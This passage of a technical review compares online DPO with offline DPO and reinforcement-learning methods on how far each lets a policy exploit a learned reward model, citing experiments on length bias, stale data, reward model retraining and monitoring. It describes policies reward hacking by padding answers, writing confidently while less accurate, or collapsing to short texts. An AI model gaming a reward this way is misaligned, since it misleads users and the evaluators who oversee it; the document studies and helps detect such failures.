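| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.0% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.5% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 76.2% | 76.2% | 68.6% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that there is "no consistent evidence of reward hacking" and that performance stays largely stable. This is a generous reading, because after two rounds all four scores were lower than with the original pairs, and the IFEval score had fallen by 7.6 points.

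Even steady scores would be weak evidence against reward hacking. It often shows up as padding, flattery or a confident tone in open-ended answers, while most of these benchmarks test whether the model can reach a known answer. A policy could add three useless paragraphs to every mathematics solution and still get full marks on GSM8K. IFEval is the closest of the four to everyday requests, because it tests instructions such as word limits, and its score fell the most.

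Lower scores don't prove reward hacking either, since further training can make a model forget skills for other reasons. A better test would have people, or a strong judge not used in training, compare the policies' answers to prompts like those in training. If the learned reward rose while these judgements stalled or worsened, that would be evidence of over-optimisation.

The researchers' theoretical case for online DPO assumes access to the true reward, so it doesn't settle whether online DPO is safer than DPO on a fixed dataset. Selecting newly generated answers that score highly on the true reward gives the policy better examples, but answers selected with a learned reward model may only appear better.

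### What happens when the reward model sees unfamiliar answers

Offline DPO on human-labelled pairs never uses a reward model's scores, whereas online DPO relies on them even for unfamiliar answers.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a reward model can lose on unfamiliar answers. The researchers trained a gold reward model based on Llama 3 8B and used it to relabel 30,000 preference pairs. They trained three smaller proxy models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on those labels, then used PPO to train Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, against the proxies.

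To identify these answers, they also trained each proxy to predict the next token in its own training data. They called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that this predictor treated as impossible at that point. They then paired answers generated during training with the initial model's answers to the same prompts, and checked how often the proxy and the gold model ranked the same answer higher. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported answers. Random guessing would give 50%.

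If the errors were random and every pair had equal weight, 100 labels would contain about 52 more right labels than wrong ones at the higher accuracy, but only 16 more at the lower accuracy. The average push in the right direction would therefore fall by more than two-thirds.

The share of unsupported answers grew as PPO training went on. Most of the PPO variants over-optimised, including some that used a KL penalty or combined four reward models. The proposed method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens, and it kept the gold reward rising with the proxy reward. This suggests that unfamiliar answers were a major cause of the over-optimisation.

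The main experiments compare versions of PPO, so they don't measure how much damage the same errors would do under online DPO. The accuracy figures come from pairs with one answer from the initial model, whereas online DPO compares two answers from the current policy. Dai and colleagues also note that a gold model is more consistent than people, so the results may differ with human preferences.

### Which failure each method removes

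A fixed dataset with human labels keeps a reward model's errors out of training, but it can't correct the policy's behaviour on answers missing from the data. Online DPO with a frozen reward model can correct that behaviour, but it also lets the policy learn from the reward model's mistakes.

The source of the labels matters as much as the age of the answers. In the earlier three-answer example, human labellers would normally mark the worthless answer C as the loser. If the flawed reward model labelled a fixed dataset, C would win, but its share of the pairs would stay at about 2% instead of growing as it does in online DPO.

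Online DPO is therefore safer only if its reward model can still rank the policy's answers accurately late in training. Direct comparisons have produced conflicting results. Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO performed much worse than online and semi-online training, whereas Sun and colleagues found that it performed better than online training with a learned reward model.

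## Does it exploit a reward model less than reinforcement learning does?

Experiments comparing online DPO with reinforcement learning don't show that online DPO exploits a learned reward model less. Online DPO loses less performance than reinforcement learning methods when trained on answers from older versions of the policy, and it often matches or slightly beats RLOO and GRPO in final quality. But when researchers at NVIDIA trained policies on a learned reward model instead of the gold reward, both RLOO and a close relative of online DPO lost most of their gains.

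### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison of online DPO and reinforcement learning must start both from the same policy, train both on the same frozen reward model, and measure the results with a gold reward that neither trains on. It must also account for how far each policy has moved from the starting policy. Suppose method A raises the learned reward by 2 points and the gold reward by 1, while method B raises them by 1 and 0.8. The gap between the two rewards is much smaller for B, but A may have passed through the same point earlier in training. If so, B is slower but no more resistant to hacking.

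Researchers usually compare methods by their gold rewards at equal KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues found that methods differ in how much KL they need for the same gain, so plotting gold reward against learned reward is more direct. If two policies have the same learned reward, the one with the lower gold reward got more of its learned reward from the reward model's errors. The curves should also continue past the peak in gold reward to show the decline, which a table of best checkpoints leaves out.

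### Training on stale answers

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this design, although the researchers were mainly interested in speed. Training is faster if some processors generate answers while others update the policy, but the policy then learns from an older copy's answers. The researchers asked which algorithm tolerates this best.

The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters relabelled a dataset of human comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with 410 million parameters on human-written summaries, and trained a reward model from the same checkpoint on the gold labels. Each policy then trained for 256 updates, on about 130,000 answers in total. The gold model compared the policy's summaries with human-written ones, and the policy's win rate was the measure of true quality.

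The policy generated N batches of answers at a time and then trained on them one after another, so a larger N meant training on older answers. N plays the same role as s in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, so N = 1 is fully online training. At N = 64, only four versions of the policy generated answers in the whole run.

PPO did best at N = 1, the standard setting for online DPO. It did almost as well at N = 2, but its win rate fell as N grew further. RLOO's win rate fell too, even though the researchers had modified it to handle stale data. Online DPO held up much better. At N = 4 it reached a higher win rate than the others with less drift from the starting model, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

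Online DPO sees two answers per prompt, which might have given it an advantage, so the researchers added a best-of-two baseline that also samples two answers and fine-tunes the policy on the higher-scoring one. The baseline's performance got worse on stale data, so they suggest that online DPO's robustness comes from the contrast between winner and loser in its loss. That makes sense, because fine-tuning on an old winner pulls the policy back towards how its older copy wrote, whereas the DPO update depends on how the winner differs from the loser.

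Robustness to stale data does not protect a method from a flawed reward model, because a method that keeps learning from old answers will also keep learning from the reward model's mistakes. When PPO trained on stale answers, its results followed roughly the same curve of win rate against drift, only more slowly. Stale data therefore caused too little optimisation, the opposite of over-optimisation.

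In the tests with larger models, robustness to stale data and resistance to over-optimisation did not always improve together. With the reward model fixed at 410 million parameters, increasing the policy to 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters made online DPO much less sensitive to stale data. For the largest policy, even N = 64 came close to the best result. With the policy fixed at 410 million parameters, a larger reward model reduced over-optimisation, since the policy reached the same win rate with less drift. But it didn't make training on stale data more robust, and at N = 64 the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate.

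The way the researchers measured drift adds some uncertainty to the comparison between algorithms. They used the perplexity of the starting model on the policy's summaries, which shows how unlikely the starting model finds them. KL divergence also depends on the policy's entropy, the spread of its own distribution:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (average of −log π_ref over the policy's answers) − (entropy of π)

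Perplexity measures only the first term. A policy that always wrote the starting model's most likely summary would have low perplexity but a large KL divergence. If one algorithm narrows the policy's range of answers more than another does, the plots understate how far its policy has drifted from the starting model.

### How harder optimisation affects drift

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested online DPO with four sampled answers per prompt, training only on the best and the worst. The reward gap within a pair roughly doubled, close to the factor of 1.8 expected if rewards follow a bell curve. The policy reached the same gold win rate in half as many steps, but it drifted further. Training several times on each batch also caused more drift for the same win rate.

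This is some of the first direct evidence on pairing the best answer with the worst under a learned reward model. It is consistent with the worry that wider selection favours answers the reward model scores too highly, but it doesn't prove this, because the gold win rate did not fall and the extra drift could come from larger updates.

The same paper includes two larger demonstrations, but neither tests resistance to reward hacking. Online DPO raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot against human-written answers from 31.8% to 57.2%, while its answers grew from about 198 to 286 tokens. GPT-4o both labelled the pairs that trained the reward model and judged the final answers, so any bias it had would have raised both the reward model's scores and the win rate. In the school mathematics demonstration, the model trained with online DPO solved 52.2% of problems, against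 50.3% for PPO in earlier work by other researchers. The reward was an exact match with the correct answer, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

Online DPO is no longer the strongest option for stale data, according to Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. They report better performance and faster training than online DPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. Their objective comes from GFlowNets, a family of models that learn to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward. At the optimal policy π\*, an answer's implicit reward plus β log Z(x) equals its learned reward, which is the equation behind DPO. Trajectory balance penalises the squared error in this equation under the current policy. The equation should hold for any answer, so old answers remain useful.

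The project page for *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* claims a better trade-off than earlier methods between win rate and KL divergence on the Reddit summaries. If so, online DPO has no special advantage at equal KL. But trajectory balance aims at the same π\* as soft-label online DPO, and the reward model's errors are part of that target. The system can also use reward to choose which stored answers to reuse, which would favour overrated answers if the reward model is flawed.

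### The same policy with a perfect and a flawed reward

The experiments by Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA show most clearly how much worse each method performs with a learned reward model. The team trained policies directly on a gold reward, then repeated the training with a reward model fitted to gold-labelled pairs.

The gold reward model was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, which has 340 billion parameters. The policies started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 100,000 answers from a larger model. To build the preference data, they used the fine-tuned model to generate several answers to each of 120,000 prompts. They labelled the answer with the highest gold reward as the winner and a random other answer as the loser.

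Sun and colleagues compared RLOO with their softmax version of soft-label DPO, sampling four answers per prompt for both. The table shows the share of 1,024 test prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Training | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on gold-labelled pairs | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online softmax DPO, gold reward | 78.6% | 85.7% |
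| RLOO, gold reward | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online softmax DPO, learned reward | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| RLOO, learned reward | 57.3% | 52.6% |

With the gold reward, softmax DPO was a better optimiser than RLOO, clearly so at 70 billion parameters, and its KL divergence grew more slowly. But the gold reward has no errors to exploit, and with the learned reward this advantage nearly disappeared. Measured by average gold score, softmax DPO at 8 billion parameters kept 19% of the improvement it had made with the gold reward, and RLOO kept 15%. At 70 billion, they kept 8% and 5%. Softmax DPO's average scores were still higher than RLOO's, but only by 0.01 to 0.03 points, and a better optimiser might gain that much without being any less prone to reward hacking. On a second set of prompts, from AlpacaEval, softmax DPO had the higher win rate at 8 billion parameters and RLOO at 70 billion.

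Both online methods also did much worse than offline DPO, which learned directly from the same gold-labelled pairs without using a reward model. The 70-billion-parameter online runs covered only about 13% of the prompts, but longer training would probably not have closed the gap, since the gold reward dropped while the learned reward kept rising.

The reward models may have been unusually weak. They started from the same fine-tuned checkpoints as the policies and trained for a single pass over pairs that each contained the best of several answers and a random one. As the policy improves, both of its answers start to resemble the best answers in those pairs, and the reward model had rarely been trained to tell two good answers apart. Sun and colleagues conclude that simply training a reward model on the preference dataset is probably not sufficient, and leave better training to future work.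 The 8-billion-parameter reward model also used the Bradley-Terry loss while the larger one used regression, so differences between them can't be attributed to size alone.

Three features of the experiment limit what it says about online DPO:

- Every result comes from the checkpoint with the highest gold reward on a validation set. If one method had declined more slowly after its peak, this selection would hide the difference.
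- The published KL curves cover only training on the gold reward, so they don't allow a comparison at equal KL under the learned reward.
- The researchers did not test online DPO with hard labels, its usual form. Their labels may have been nearly hard in practice, because they multiplied the reward gap by a factor of 10 to 30 in the 70-billion-parameter runs. For two answers, that turns a gap of 0.2 points into a target preference of between 88% and 99.8%.

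Results for the 8-billion-parameter policies are averages of three runs, while those for the 70-billion-parameter policies come from single runs. Small differences in the larger models' results therefore mean little, but the drop from about 80% to about 53% is too large to be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues expect fully online training to be more vulnerable to reward hacking than iterative offline training, which generates new answers only a few times and updates the reference model after each round. In their tests, the gold win rate rose with every round for both methods. But the gold model supplied the rewards throughout, so these runs don't test whether fewer rounds of sampling limit the hacking of a learned reward model.

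### Online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, compared online DPO with GRPO, starting every policy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the learned reward model Athene-RM-8B to score responses to open-ended instructions and an automatic checker to score answers to mathematics problems.

The table shows scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, each judged by a language model, and one mathematics test. The mathematics scores come from separate policies trained only on mathematics.

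| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

Online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO scored too similarly on mathematics to rank. With the learned reward model, online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four combinations of benchmark and judge, and GRPO won the fourth, Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4o. Online DPO is thus at least competitive with GRPO when both train on the same reward model.

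This comparison tests the effect of score size better than one with standard GRPO would. Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO formula subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. An answer with an extreme score could therefore have a correspondingly large influence on the GRPO update, while online DPO used only the ranking. If extreme scores had been a serious problem, GRPO should have done much worse than online DPO on both benchmarks.

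The results still don't measure how much either method exploited Athene. The researchers report no KL divergence for the policies, and they don't plot the judges' scores against the learned reward. They also chose each checkpoint by its length-adjusted Athene score, which guards against the most obvious form of hacking before the comparison begins, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length too. A policy could therefore have exploited Athene's length bias heavily during training without the table showing it.

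Online DPO's answers grew longer with the learned reward. When the mathematics checker supplied the reward, answers gradually lengthened in stable runs but collapsed to very short texts in unstable ones. Early in training, the policy's shorter answers were more likely to be correct, so the preferred answers in the training pairs tended to be short. The researchers describe the collapse as reward hacking, but it doesn't fit the strict definition because the reward on held-out problems also fell.

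After online DPO with the learned reward on the open-ended instructions alone, accuracy on Math500 also fell, from 47.4% to 35.0%. The drop could reflect what Athene rewards or ordinary forgetting, and there is no matching figure for GRPO to show whether its accuracy would have fallen less. When online DPO trained on both kinds of reward at once, Math500 accuracy rose to 57.3% and the instruction scores remained high.

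Lanchantin and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the policy's next-token choices, which falls when the policy becomes more certain what to write. In the mathematics runs, entropy fell sharply under both online DPO and GRPO. Adding a term to the loss that rewards higher entropy did not reliably prevent this. Entropy fell less with the learned reward model, perhaps because its scores change gradually instead of jumping between right and wrong. (Offline DPO showed no fall, but the measurement used answers from the original model, so it could have missed one.)

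Lower entropy can make reward hacking easier for both methods, because when a policy's answers are similar, a small consistent bias in the reward model decides more of the comparisons between them.

### What it costs to discard the size of a score

Hard labels limit the influence of a wildly wrong score, but they discard information when the scores are right. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this loss is substantial. They trained Qwen2-7B with feedback from a larger language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Online DPO received the larger model's choice between two answers, while RLOO and PPO received a numerical score for each answer. RLOO and PPO needed only a fifth to a third as many labels as online DPO.

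He and colleagues also propose an algorithm of their own, direct advantage regression (DAR), which uses scores without policy-gradient reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes the policy on its own answers and gives each one the weight

(π_ref / π_t)^(α/(α+β)) · exp(A / (α+β))

where A is the answer's normalised advantage and π_t is the copy of the policy that wrote it. The coefficients α and β control how strongly the policy stays near the reference model and near its current self. The algorithm caps the weight so that a single answer cannot dominate.

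GPT-4-Turbo judged each policy's answers against the reference model's. Lengths are in characters.

| Method | Summaries: win rate | Summaries: length | Helpfulness: win rate | Helpfulness: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 160 | 81.3% | 275 |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 207 | 89.8% | 654 |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 162 | 88.3% | 379 |
| PPO | 65.9% | 146 | 72.9% | 185 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of n | 98.1% | 409 | 88.3% | 502 |
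| DAR | 98.3% | 250 | 92.7% | 362 |

Online DPO and RLOO reached similar win rates, but on the helpfulness task online DPO's answers were 73% longer. He and colleagues treat this as a sign of over-optimisation. Length alone doesn't prove it, because longer answers can be more helpful, but the result doesn't support the idea that online DPO resists length bias better than RLOO. On a third task, harmlessness, the two methods had similar win rates and answer lengths.

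However, RLOO learned from the larger model's scores, while online DPO learned from its direct choices between two answers. He and colleagues found that the scores matched human preferences on the summaries 75.0% of the time and the choices 71.4% of the time. On harmlessness, the gap was 6.7 points. Online DPO therefore had less accurate labels as well as less detailed ones. A developer who ranks pairs with a scalar reward model avoids the loss of accuracy, because the ranking comes from the same scores that RLOO would use.

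DAR's success is also weak evidence that fine-grained scores help. In the researchers' tests on helpfulness, the best settings were α + β = 0.05 and a cap of 20 on the weight. While the policy still equals the reference model, an answer reaches that cap when its advantage is 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15 standard deviations above average. An answer three standard deviations above average gets the same weight. DAR therefore also ignores most differences in score among the better answers, so its lead over online DPO probably has other causes.

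He and colleagues ran a second experiment with a learned reward model based on Llama-3.1-70B, but it covered only DAR, RLOO and fine-tuning on the best answer. Including online DPO would have allowed a closer comparison.

### Is it the loss or the bounded reward?

If online DPO turns out to exploit a reward model less than reinforcement learning does, the cause might be the ranking of answers rather than the DPO loss. Ranking limits the influence of any one score, and a developer can use it with other algorithms too.

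Fine-tuning on the best of n answers also uses only the reward model's ranking, so an overrated answer can win its group but gains nothing more from a higher score. Yet in experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained this way wrote summaries two and a half times as long as those from RLOO. In tests by Noukhovitch and colleagues, the method was also less robust to stale answers than online DPO. Ignoring the size of the scores is therefore not enough to stop a policy from drifting towards a bias, and it doesn't explain why online DPO handles stale answers well.

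Another approach keeps the reinforcement-learning update and bounds the reward instead. Fu and colleagues reduced hacking in PPO, without the DPO loss, by using a sigmoid reward. Simple clipping didn't stop the hacking, so the shape of the bound appears to matter. The comparisons of online DPO with PPO, RLOO and GRPO described above did not include this version of PPO, so they can't show whether the DPO loss offers any benefit beyond that of a well-chosen bound.

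A comparison with two-sample RLOO gives part of the answer. If the reward model is used only to pick the winner, which gets a reward of 1 while the loser gets 0, the size of the score gap affects neither method's update. However, RLOO stops widening the margin βΔ when it reaches 1, whereas online DPO with hard labels never stops. Up to a constant factor, this RLOO update is the online IPO update with τ = β/2, so it has the same equilibrium.

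An experiment could separate the effect of ranking responses from the effect of the DPO loss by training four policies on one frozen reward model: RLOO with raw scores, RLOO with win-or-lose rewards, online DPO with hard labels, and online DPO with soft labels. If RLOO with win-or-lose rewards and hard-label DPO had the same gold reward at every level of the learned reward, the ranking would explain any protection against reward hacking. If hard-label DPO had a higher gold reward at the same learned reward, the loss would explain some of the protection.

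## When does the protection fail?

Hard labels limit how far one very wrong score can move the policy, but they don't help against a small error that biases many labels in the same direction. Length bias is the best-documented example. The protection also weakens as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and it may depend on how developers prepared the starting policy. Evaluation sometimes misses these failures because the judge has the same biases as the reward model.

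### Biases that repeat in every batch

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the DPO gradient encourages verbosity if the preferred answers are systematically longer. The lengths of those answers never change in a fixed dataset, but in online DPO, a policy that has learned to write longer answers also generates the next pairs, and the reward model again tends to prefer the longer answer in each.

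Even a weak bias toward longer answers can skew the preference pairs. Dong and colleagues sampled several answers to each of 2,000 prompts and measured the correlation between length and reward. It averaged 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, another open model. If scores and lengths follow bell curves and each pair contains the best and worst of eight answers, the winner is longer in about 55% of pairs at a correlation of 0.06 and 65% at 0.19. Some of this preference for length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

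After three rounds of iterative DPO with the less biased reward model, the policy still wrote much longer answers than the supervised fine-tuned model. Training with UltraRM-13B made the answers another 14% longer.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported much faster growth. They trained OpenChat-3.5, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, using the 34-billion-parameter reward model Starling-RM-34B. Without a length penalty, the average answer grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600 in three rounds. Each round used the latest policy as its reference model, so the loss in the third round no longer tied the policy to its original style. One of their examples of verbosity uses a numbered list to explain why the moon is visible by day, and wrongly claims that a full moon is almost as luminous as the sun.

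In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), more than 60% of the growth in answer length came from offline DPO, before the policy trained on any of its own answers. The starting 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 901 characters per answer. Offline DPO on 10,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback raised the average to 1,409. Four rounds of iterative DPO, with the small pairwise reward model PairRM as the labeller, then raised it to 1,709.

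When the policy instead labelled its pairs with its own implicit reward, the average length reached 2,412 characters. The PairRM run used a β ten times smaller, which should have allowed more drift, so the separate reward model probably limited the growth. But in both runs, the policy's implicit reward became less accurate at picking the more honest or more harmless of two answers. That test measures which existing answers the policy favours, not what it writes.

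The clearest evidence that labels cause answers to grow longer comes from offline training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), one model learned from pairs in which the larger model's answer was always labelled as better, and another learned from the same answers relabelled by GPT-4o. The second model wrote about 200 characters more per answer, probably because GPT-4o favours longer answers.

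Newer reward models haven't eliminated length bias. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer under fully online DPO. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and reward in reward models it describes as trained to have no length bias. The correlation alone doesn't determine how much longer a policy's answers would become, because that also depends on the policy and on when training stops.

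### A reward model that falls behind the policy

A frozen reward model is trained on answers written before the policy starts to change, but the policy can move very far from the starting model. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's early work on Claude, in which the average ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's exceeded exp(25), or about 70 billion. The reward model is then ranking answers that the starting model would almost never have written.

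Developers can respond by collecting labels on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how much repeatedly retraining the reward model helps. They used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, mostly with 70-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs of answers, and they trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

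In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Reward models trained on the preference data from all rounds gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

Those later reward models also had more data, which would help even if the answers weren't newer. But reward models trained only on the latest round's 1,000 instructions also avoided the collapse, so newer answers seem to help on their own. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

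Retraining worked best when the policy also restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model in each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, which they attribute to falling entropy. Starting each round from a mixture of earlier policy weights gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the most over-optimised runs.

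This suggests a risk for online DPO, which normally continues from the current policy. If almost every answer contains the same exploit, even an accurate new reward model will have few pairs to compare in which one answer lacks it. Dong and colleagues continued from the previous policy between rounds of iterative DPO and saw no loss in performance, but they kept the same reward model throughout, so they didn't test recovery with a new one. Wolf and colleagues' results come from PPO on very small models, and nobody has shown that the same amount of retraining would protect online DPO.

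### Does a cautious starting policy help?

Developers often run offline DPO first and train online afterwards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger β in the offline stage makes the online stage less safe. This is unexpected, because a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Qwen3-14B was trained with offline DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β (0.310, 1.000 and 2.379). Each resulting policy was then trained online on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as its reward. The true reward was the proportion of correct final answers.

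To measure hacking, the researchers divided the learned reward and the accuracy by their values at the start of the online stage, then added up the amounts by which the scaled reward exceeded the scaled accuracy over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, rising with β. The researchers attribute the rise to the policy writing a narrower range of answers when β is high. In their account, the reward models disagree more about these answers, and online training exploits the disagreement.

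The measurements give this explanation little support. The three starting policies had almost identical entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one's entropy rose slightly during online training. The paper's proof also shows that entropy rises with β, which contradicts the explanation. Disagreement between the reward models did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the answers moved closer to the reward models' training data.

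The ranking of the three totals is weak evidence too. Three unrelated numbers have a one-in-six chance of falling in increasing order, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The online penalty was also stronger at higher β, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

The result may be an artifact of how hacking was measured. For β = 0.310, the gap fell as low as −3 million. That could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide all later accuracies by about 0.0000001. Any later correct answer would make the gap hugely negative, and the total ignores negative gaps. The run with the lowest β might therefore have a low total even if it hacked as much as the others.

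The online stage used a policy gradient rather than online DPO, with normalised rewards and a penalty on the squared log-ratio between the policy and its starting point. Hard-label online DPO would ignore the size of the reward scores, so disagreement about them would matter only when it changed which answer was preferred.

A related effect is still possible in online DPO. Suppose both stages use soft labels and converge, and the offline policy becomes the reference model for the online stage. The final policy is then

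π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_off(x, y)/β_off + r̂(x, y)/β_on)

where r_off is the reward implied by the offline preferences, r̂ is the learned reward used online, and π_ref is the original reference model. If the offline preferences put a hacked answer one point below an honest one, the offline stage multiplies the odds of the hack by exp(−1/β_off). This factor is 0.04 for β_off = 0.310 and 0.66 for β_off = 2.379. The less cautious offline stage would therefore hand over a policy with about 17 times lower odds of writing the hack.

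This benefit depends on the offline preferences. If they favour padding, as the reward model does, a smaller β makes the starting policy's responses more padded. Neither a high nor a low β is safe in general, and *Pessimism's Paradox* doesn't establish which is better for online DPO.

### When the judge has the same bias

Liu, Zhou and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a reward model trained on rankings that GPT-4 had generated, and they also used GPT-4 to judge the policy. Any bias the reward model had picked up from GPT-4 could therefore raise both the learned reward and the win rate.

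AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled win rate removes one such bias. It is calculated from a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes a term for the difference in length between the answers. Setting that term to zero gives an estimate of how often the policy would win if the two answers were equally long. The table compares this estimate with the raw win rate and with scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which also use a language model as the judge.

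| Policy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO on the first dataset | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds of iterative DPO | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Iterative DPO without the length penalty has the highest raw win rate, at 57.6%. When length is controlled for, its win rate is 45.5%, five points below the version with the penalty. If every prompt were alike, the gap between its raw and controlled win rates would mean that extra length alone had raised the odds of winning by about 60%. But the controlled win rate is still 16 points higher than after the first dataset, so length doesn't account for all of the progress on this benchmark. Results on the other two benchmarks got worse over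 the same rounds.

Using a judge that is not corrected for length can also lead researchers to choose the wrong reward model. Dong and colleagues compared a policy trained with UltraRM-13B with one trained on their own reward model plus a length penalty. The UltraRM-13B policy wrote longer responses on Arena-Hard, with an average length of 745 against 382, and scored higher there, by 24.3 to 22.1. But it scored much lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval, by 20.7% to 38.1%. The researchers suspect that UltraRM-13B gave higher scores to code with many comments, which look helpful but people found useless.

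Length control leaves other shared biases in place, such as a preference for confident wording or elaborate formatting. Dong and colleagues had a policy with a length-controlled win rate of 44.8%, but it did much worse on academic benchmarks. They used human evaluation on randomly chosen prompts to select a policy that scored 31.3% instead. The win rate also depends on the judge's configuration, and a different one gave the selected policy 37.2%.

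### What to watch during a run

Developers can score the policy's fresh answers with a second reward model that isn't used in training. If the training reward keeps rising while the second model's score stalls, the policy is probably exploiting errors that the two models don't share. The check misses errors they do share, which are likely if both learned from the same preference data or from labels by the same language model. If developers regularly choose checkpoints by the second model's score, they are also optimising for that score, which makes it a less independent check.

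The average reward can rise even when some answers become useless. If 98% of answers gain 0.2 points and 2% lose 5 points, the average still rises by about 0.1. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the distribution of learned rewards with that of gold rewards. At high KL divergence the two distributions moved apart again, even in later rounds when their averages were close. Developers without a gold model can make the same comparison with the second reward model and read the answers on which the two models disagree most.

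Accuracy on a fixed set of answers cannot replace this check. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that an attempt to remove a single bias from a reward model can succeed, do harm, or cause a shift to a different bias, all with identical results on a fixed test set. The outcome depends on the starting policy, so developers have to examine the answers that the trained policy writes.

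Average length is the easiest sign of reward hacking to track, and a steady rise on similar prompts is a reason to read samples. But stable or falling length doesn't mean the policy has stopped hacking. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

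Caveats take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. In an experiment with four random seeds per setting, the damage didn't appear without the penalty. The model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, nor did its tendency to give way to users. Online DPO could have the same problem, because the penalty would cause some cautious answers to be rejected in preference pairs, but the experiment didn't test this.

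A sudden acceleration in KL divergence can be an early sign of trouble, but no single value signals danger in every setup. The collapse in Wolf and colleagues' first round came near a KL of 200, but that figure is specific to their small models and PPO settings. KL also adds up over tokens, so it doubles when answers become twice as long at the same divergence per token. Developers who refresh the reference model should keep measuring KL against the original, because KL against the new reference restarts at zero. Even then, a policy can make a rare exploit thousands of times more likely with little change in KL.

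Falling diversity can mean that the policy has settled on a formula that scores well. Developers can track the entropy of its next-token choices, or sample several answers to each prompt and measure how much they differ. Neither measure can distinguish a useful habit from a hack, because a policy that has learned the right answer also becomes less varied. Both also miss padding that uses different words each time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the most prominent stylistic features of each answer, such as vividness or conciseness, and found that the mix moved steadily away from that of the first DPO model under iterative DPO. This method can reveal a narrowing style that entropy misses, but only in the features that researchers listed.

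Blind human comparison comes closest to measuring the real goal. Raters see answers from the current policy and an earlier one in random order, without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a modest decline can go unnoticed. A fault that affects 1% of answers has about a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample.

Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer can still see its length and tone. People tend to prefer the longer of two equally good answers, and they can't penalise a confident error that they don't recognise. Raters who check the facts and compare answers of similar length can catch some of the faults that they would reward if they judged quickly.

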